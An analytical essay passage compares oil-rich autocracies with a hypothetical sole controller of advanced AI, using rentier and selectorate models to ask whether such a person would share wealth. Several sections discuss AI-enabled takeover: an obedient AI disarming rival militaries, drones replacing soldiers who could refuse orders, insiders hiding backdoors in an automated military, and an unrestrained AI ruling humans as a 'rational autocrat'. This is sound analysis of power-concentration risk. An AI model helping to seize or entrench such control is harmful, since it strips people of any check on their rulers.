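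The predatory regimes did have a different history from Kuwait's. Kuwait's ruler had long bargained with merchants, while Obiang's uncle had terrorized Equatorial Guinea and Angola went straight from colonial rule to civil war. History may also explain why Gulf ruling families could remove a ruler who ignored the danger of revolt, as Oman's did in 1970.

But old institutions cannot easily explain sudden changes. Oman had the same dynasty, tribes and British protectors before and after the coup, but its policy changed within days. Gulf states with a shared history also had different results at the same time. In 1969 infant mortality was 172 per 1,000 births in Oman and 57 in Qatar, according to the World Bank's *Infant Mortality Rate for Qatar*. Qatar had been exporting oil for nearly two decades by then, and its services had expanded since the protests of 1963.

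The political scientists Dan Slater and Benjamin Smith suggest that early opposition makes rulers build stronger states, which could then provide better services. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent increase in state capacity after mass movements appeared, even where welfare improved. Oil money lets a government hire foreign doctors and teachers without first learning to collect taxes or regulate businesses. Gulf governments have done less well at those two tasks.

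A capable institution may also serve only the ruling circle. *Drowning in Oil* distinguishes institutions that extract rent from those that distribute money and power. Angola's rulers protected the extractive institutions and weakened the distributive ones. As a result, foreign banks could trust Sonangol, but citizens could not rely on a local clinic.

Turkmenistan is also a problem for explanations based on inherited institutions. The Soviet Union left it with near-universal schooling and hospitals across the country. Niyazov only had to maintain this welfare state, whereas Qaboos had to build one from nothing. Yet Niyazov cut it while gas income was rising.

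## What the explanations predict for a sole controller of advanced AI

Every ruler in these comparisons needed other people. Qaboos needed soldiers to defeat Oman's rebels, and Obiang needs foreign companies to pump oil and guards to protect him. A sole AI controller might not need anyone, because this person would have an obedient AI system that could do nearly all economic, administrative and military work.

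Nobody has sole control of advanced AI today, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how someone could gain it. A company or government first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people. The AI then speeds up AI research until it far surpasses its makers. Whoever controls it could soon automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army and disarm every other military power. If the AI obeyed a company's chief executive, he would probably become a dictator in practice.

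Forethought considers a private company less likely to get that far than a government, because the company's own government could take it over. Nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such a change would be. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks rule by a few oligarchs is improbable, calling it a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for everyone in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten). The case also assumes the AI keeps obeying. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers have no agreed way to ensure this.

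### Twenty thousand dollars for everyone

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AGI is more like oil than like the steam engine because it takes enormous capital to develop, few people control it, and its owners do not need a population for revenue. They therefore expect powerful people and organizations to stop investing in ordinary people.

For a sole controller, AI would be a better source of income than oil. A ruler who relies on oil needs foreign buyers and open shipping lanes, while the controller could order robots to make whatever he wanted. Drago and Laine add that AI cannot run out, so he would have no reason to prepare for its end by developing his people's skills.

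The rent-per-citizen explanation is the most hopeful, because sharing could become very cheap. Suppose the controller ruled the whole world and gave everyone $20,000 a year, slightly less than the estimated transfer to each Kuwaiti citizen.

$20,000 × 8.2 billion people = $164 trillion a year

Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses IMF projections, puts world output this year at $123.6 trillion.

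| World output | Output per person | Share needed to give everyone $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $123.6 trillion (today) | $15,000 | 133% |
| $1,236 trillion (ten times today's) | $151,000 | 13% |
| $12,360 trillion (a hundred times today's) | $1.5 million | 1.3% |

This is the T/r calculation with the whole world as citizens. It slightly overstates how much the controller has to spend, because some output must pay for chips, power plants and repairs. If those took half the output, giving each person $20,000 would cost 2.7 percent of the rent in the last row.

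MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rough argument for growth on this scale. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked almost around the clock, it could do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, and it might cost $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots could double about twice a year if their owner reinvested everything. If the whole economy kept up that pace, output would grow a hundredfold in a little over three years, compared with about 156 years at 3 percent annual growth. Energy need not prevent this, since the sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a hundred times what the world uses now.

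Fast growth would also give the controller a reason to postpone sharing. A dollar that doubles twice a year becomes about $1,000 in five years, so he could tell himself that the money for one clinic now would pay for a thousand later. But people who have lost their wages would still need food during those five years.

The $20,000 might also buy less than it does today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable in a rich economy. A sole controller who wanted to prevent this could set aside enough farmland and electricity for people.

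A low cost does not give a ruler a reason to share. Equatorial Guinea's government could have greatly improved people's lives for less than 5 percent of its oil rent, but did not. It is hard to see why it would have acted differently if the cost had been 1.3 percent rather than 5 percent. *Against the permanent underclass* approvingly quotes a writer who sees no compelling reason for things to change just because wealth grows another tenfold or hundredfold.

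### Ruling without supporters

Selectorate theory makes a much bleaker prediction. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators currently need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. If obedient AI did the supporters' work, the winning coalition (W) would shrink toward zero. In the worked example, spending on the public falls to nothing along with it.

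The controller could also stop paying the people close to him. Obiang's relatives and Angola's generals grew rich partly because their presidents needed them. A controller whose army consisted of drones that obeyed him directly would not need his generals' loyalty, so being close to him would no longer guarantee a fortune.

Soldiers and police also restrain governments in ways that do not depend on money. Kulveit and colleagues explain that soldiers and police can overthrow a government that harms them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others do it. They can also refuse particular orders. Replacing them with automated forces would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that power will pass from people in general to AI systems, but this part of their argument applies equally well to one person whom the AI obeys.

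Human loyalty can fade, and a dictator's heirs have to win it again. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

W might not quite reach zero, because an engineer might maintain the computers, know a password or hide a backdoor (a secret way to take control) in the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders or hackers could seize an automated military in such ways. But a few engineers would still be a tiny coalition. The controller could make them rich or have the AI watch them, without building clinics for anyone else.

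This prediction is somewhat uncertain, because Gulf rulers with small coalitions shared their oil wealth widely. A ruler with a tiny coalition can still be generous, at least when the ruler has something else to fear.

### When revolt cannot succeed

Under the sharing condition, a ruler gains from spending on welfare only if it lowers the ruler's chance of losing power by enough to justify the cost. If no revolt could succeed, that chance would already be zero and welfare could not lower it.

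Even a small chance of overthrow might be worth paying to reduce, because the controller would have so much to lose. Suppose output is a hundred times today's and he values power at twenty years of that output, or about $247,000 trillion. Giving everyone $20,000 for a year would then pay for itself if it reduced his risk of overthrow that year by 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500.

He would still compare welfare with other ways of staying safe. If surveillance and drones removed the same risk for $10 trillion, a purely selfish controller would buy those and keep the other $154 trillion. So the bleak prediction can hold even if revolt is possible, as long as controlling people costs much less than keeping them content.

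Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's finding that mass movements led oil-rich autocrats, including Oman's, to build welfare states. But they give three reasons why this finding offers little hope once AI replaces human labor.

They argue first that welfare won by threats does not break the resource curse, because the ruler would still prefer to neglect his people. This is true, but it mostly concerns what to call the result. Oman's ruler funded vaccines partly out of fear, and the children who survived were no worse off for his motive.

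Drago and Laine also expect the concessions to be unstable, since a ruler who gives in can return to repression later. Oman has kept its public services, but Turkmenistan ended its free utilities with little resistance from a population that could not organize. A controller who could stop all organizing would be in the Turkmen government's position, even if he had started with benefits like Oman's.

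Their remaining argument is that AI would make states far better at finding and defeating opponents. They expect governments to spot nearly every major threat and think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as people's last resort against a bad government, and similarly suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. This is by far the strongest of the three arguments, and the worry about unstable concessions largely depends on it. No state has yet had such tools, so the evidence is indirect. Equatorial Guinea's rulers and Niyazov plundered when revolt had little chance, but it is less well established that safe rulers plunder than that fearful rulers share.

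Drago and Laine prefer two other remedies: strong democratic institutions like Norway's and an economy that depends on many kinds of human work. But a sole controller of advanced AI would already have escaped democratic control and would not need human workers.

Some of the evidence in this literature is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. Drago and Laine ask why most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo are poor when the country has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion. But minerals still underground earn no rent, so the figure cannot show what rulers do with rent.

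*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, March 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, contains a more serious mistake. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, its examples of oil-dependent states, live in "abject poverty". Omani and Saudi citizens have free schooling and health care, and only about 1 Omani child in 100 dies before the age of five. The error makes neglect look inevitable by leaving out what happened in Oman, the best-documented case of an oil-rich ruler who provided for his people even though he had little economic need of them.

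### When people's work adds nothing

A controller might expect to rule for a very long time, especially if AI-developed medicines lengthened his life. In Olson's theory, a long time horizon makes a ruler look after his subjects because he can tax what they go on to produce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most governments now depend on taxing people, which gives them a reason to support education and innovation. That reason weakens as AI produces more of the output and more tax revenue comes from AI.

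*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's theory to an AI that nobody can restrain. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Each year it can seize everything or take a limited amount as tax.

Seizing everything brings in S the first year but only s in each later year, because people have little reason to produce what they will lose. Taxing brings in T every year. S is larger than T, and Thompson assumes T is larger than s. The AI values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1.

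- Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ).
- Seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and need not die. He concludes that it would probably rule as a "rational autocrat". Even if it enslaved people, it would provide them with food, medical care and education as long as doing so increased what it could extract from them.

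His conclusion depends on people producing something the AI wants. The invented numbers below illustrate what happens as human work loses its value.

| What people produce | S | s | T | Patience needed for taxing to be better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 100 | 10 | 40 | δ of at least 0.67 |
| Very little | 100 | 0 | 1 | δ of at least 0.99 |
| Nothing of use | 100 | 0 | 0 | No δ below 1 is enough |
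| Less than robots could on the same land | 100 | 5 | 1 | No δ below 1 is enough |

Thompson's assumption that seizing everything lowers later income fails in the last row. If people grow crops worth 1 a year on land where robots could earn 5, a ruler who takes the land gains every year afterward, so the more patient he is, the more eager he is to evict them.

Thompson answers the objection that a superior AI would not need human work. The AI's computing power might be so valuable for hard problems, such as interstellar engineering, that the AI would do better to leave zinc to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people's work is worth something, which may be less than the cost of their food. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hypothetical robot does the work of five people for $25,000 a year in running costs. Once such robots were plentiful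 and cheap to build, nobody would pay a person much more than $5,000 a year for the same work. If running costs fell by 90%, that limit would fall to $500.

The other protections in Thompson's paper would not help much either. People can escape a greedy AI by moving to a rival's territory, but a sole controller has no rivals. They can threaten to produce nothing unless the AI pays in advance, but that only works if it wants what they make. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop, but they would have to own something it wanted.

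A controller would not necessarily evict people whose work had become worthless. As Thompson notes, an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to rob them, and a controller might let them farm any land he had no plans for. They would then survive as subsistence farmers while the rest of the economy grew a hundredfold.

A human controller might be less patient than Thompson's AI, because he might expect to die. He might also want things that only people can give him, such as company or admiration, although a few thousand courtiers could provide those and he would not need the rest of humanity. The largest difference is that he might care what happens to other people, which Thompson's AI by definition does not.

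### How much kindness is enough

If these predictions are right, a sole controller would have no selfish reason to share and little selfish reason not to, since a comfortable income for everyone might cost him about 1 percent of output. Threats and supporters partly determined oil rulers' choices, but the controller's would depend mostly on his values.

Some writers find this reassuring. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander accepts that cheap AI labor would remove a major reason for countries to serve their citizens. But he thinks the world might become so rich that private charity and a tiny amount of redistribution would let even the poor live very well. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also expects extreme abundance to meet everyone's material needs if humans stay in control.

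A simple model shows how little kindness this could take. Suppose doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. An extra dollar is then worth 1/x to someone with an income of x. The controller spends c on himself and values a stranger's welfare at a fraction b of his own. He keeps giving until a dollar is worth as much to him in a stranger's hands as in his own, so b/x = 1/c, and each stranger ends up with x = bc.

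If total output is R and there are N other people, then c + Nx = R, and each person receives:

x = bR/(1 + Nb)

The table applies this to 8.2 billion people when output is a hundred times today's.

| How much he values a stranger compared with himself (b) | Share of output he gives away | Each person's income |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 89% | $1.3 million |
| One hundred-billionth | 8% | $114,000 |
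| One trillionth | 0.8% | $12,000 |
| Nothing | 0% | $0 |

By this calculation, a sole controller who cared a hundred-billionth as much about each stranger as about himself would make everyone in the world well off. Almost anyone who is not a psychopath seems to care at least that much.

Real rulers have failed this test, though. With Equatorial Guinea's $13.2 billion in rent and 1.2 million people, the same formula predicts that the ruler would spend $500 on each person even if he valued each at only one 25-millionth of himself. Obiang may have cared even less than that, but he also had relatives to pay and coups to prevent, and money he gave away could not protect him. A perfectly safe controller would not face those pressures, so Obiang's record is evidence against the optimistic view but does not refute it.

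The model's weakest assumption is that the controller's own wants become less urgent as he gets richer. That is probably true of his wants for houses and food, but it may not be true of his ambitions. Drago and Laine suggest that powerful people might want to colonize Mars, excavate the oceans, or spend vast resources on making their position secure. If every extra dollar for a project is worth as much to him as the last, he stops giving at the same point however rich he becomes. A controller who gave each person $500 when output was ten times today's would still give $500 when it was a hundred times today's.

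Expansion into space could absorb practically any amount of output. Two commenters on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disagree about whether one person would have a use for so much. One doubts that a person can do much with a whole planet that he can't do with half of one. The other replies that the extra resources would matter if they let him live twice as long. Niyazov had far less money than a sole controller of advanced AI would have, yet he spent billions on marble and monuments while he cut pensions.

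Cruelty is a simpler problem. If the controller enjoys other people's suffering or wants revenge on some of them, b is negative for those people, and more wealth gives him more ways to hurt them. Unlike today's dictators, he would not need guards willing to carry out his orders, because his machines would do it.

A sole controller might also be generous to a small group and ignore everyone else. A reader of Astral Codex Ten predicts that people will have to pass some man-made filter to count as "good enough for utopia". The Gulf monarchies already use citizenship as such a filter. Most of Qatar's residents lack it, and Kuwait has revoked it from tens of thousands of people. Both governments could afford to include more people, which suggests that a controller might share only with the nation, faith or family he considers his own.

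The optimistic view is more plausible if several people control AI than if one does. Suppose that each of ten controllers has a 30 percent chance of being generous, independently of the others, and that one generous controller could support everyone. The chance that at least one is generous is then 97 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single controller.

Sultan Said of Oman and Sheikh Shakhbut of Abu Dhabi lost power partly because they would not spend. A sole controller of advanced AI would get his position by building or seizing an AI system, not by being chosen for his generosity, and nobody could replace him if he turned out to be a miser.

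Even a generous controller could change his mind or leave everything to a less generous heir. *The benevolence of the butcher* says that to prevent this, a sole owner of AI would have to become immortal and keep a binding vow never to abandon his promised values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might make such vows possible, because people could program it to enforce a commitment indefinitely. A cruel ruler could use the same technology to make his cruelty permanent.

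Comfort might not satisfy people in any case. *AI 2040*, a scenario of how AI could go well, ends with a permanent underclass that is rich by 2026 standards. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, from July 2026, objects that nobody should treat this as an acceptable default. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish people who keep their wealth but lose their influence from people who struggle to meet basic needs. A kind controller would keep people out of poverty but leave them without influence, much as Kuwaitis today have salaries but no parliament.

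### While the controller still needs people

A controller would probably become independent of other people only gradually. Drago and Laine expect people to keep some manual jobs for a time, because AI may master office work before robots can do physical work. During that time he would still need electricians, soldiers and chip factories, and his position would be much like an oil ruler's. A strike or mutiny could hurt him, so providing welfare could still make him safer.

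Foreign governments could also hurt him. Forethought notes that they might threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips. It recommends giving countries outside the first AGI project major benefits and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty, because they might otherwise try to steal the AI or attack. The sharing condition, applied between countries, gives a controller a reason to share with governments that could stop him, but not necessarily a reason to care how those governments treat their own people.

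Sharing would be most expensive when people had the most power to demand it. If output had only doubled, paying everyone $20,000 would take 66 percent of it, and even $2,000 each would take nearly 7 percent. Once output had grown a hundredfold, the same payments would take a trivial share, but the controller might no longer need anybody. Angola had a similar timing problem, since the rebel army came before the oil wealth.

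People's bargaining power could also fall before AI replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. Governments could reason the same way about schools. If a selfish ruler expects robots to do the work within five years, a secondary school that takes ten years to begin raising output is a bad investment.

While they are still needed, people would be wise to secure lasting benefits. Irwin and colleagues make a version of this argument, urging governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would be a surcharge on each sale of AI services, so a 10 percent rate would raise 10 cents per dollar of sales. It could work well while several companies sell AI and an independent government collects the money. But a person who controlled both the AI and the police could repeal the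 tax at will.

A commitment built into the AI would be harder to undo. Engineers or soldiers might refuse to hand over the last jobs until the controller accepted a system that paid everyone an income and ignored any order to stop. He would resist because the AI would put the agreement above his orders, so he would no longer be quite a sole controller. The engineers would also need a reliable way to check that he had not kept a hidden means of changing the system back.
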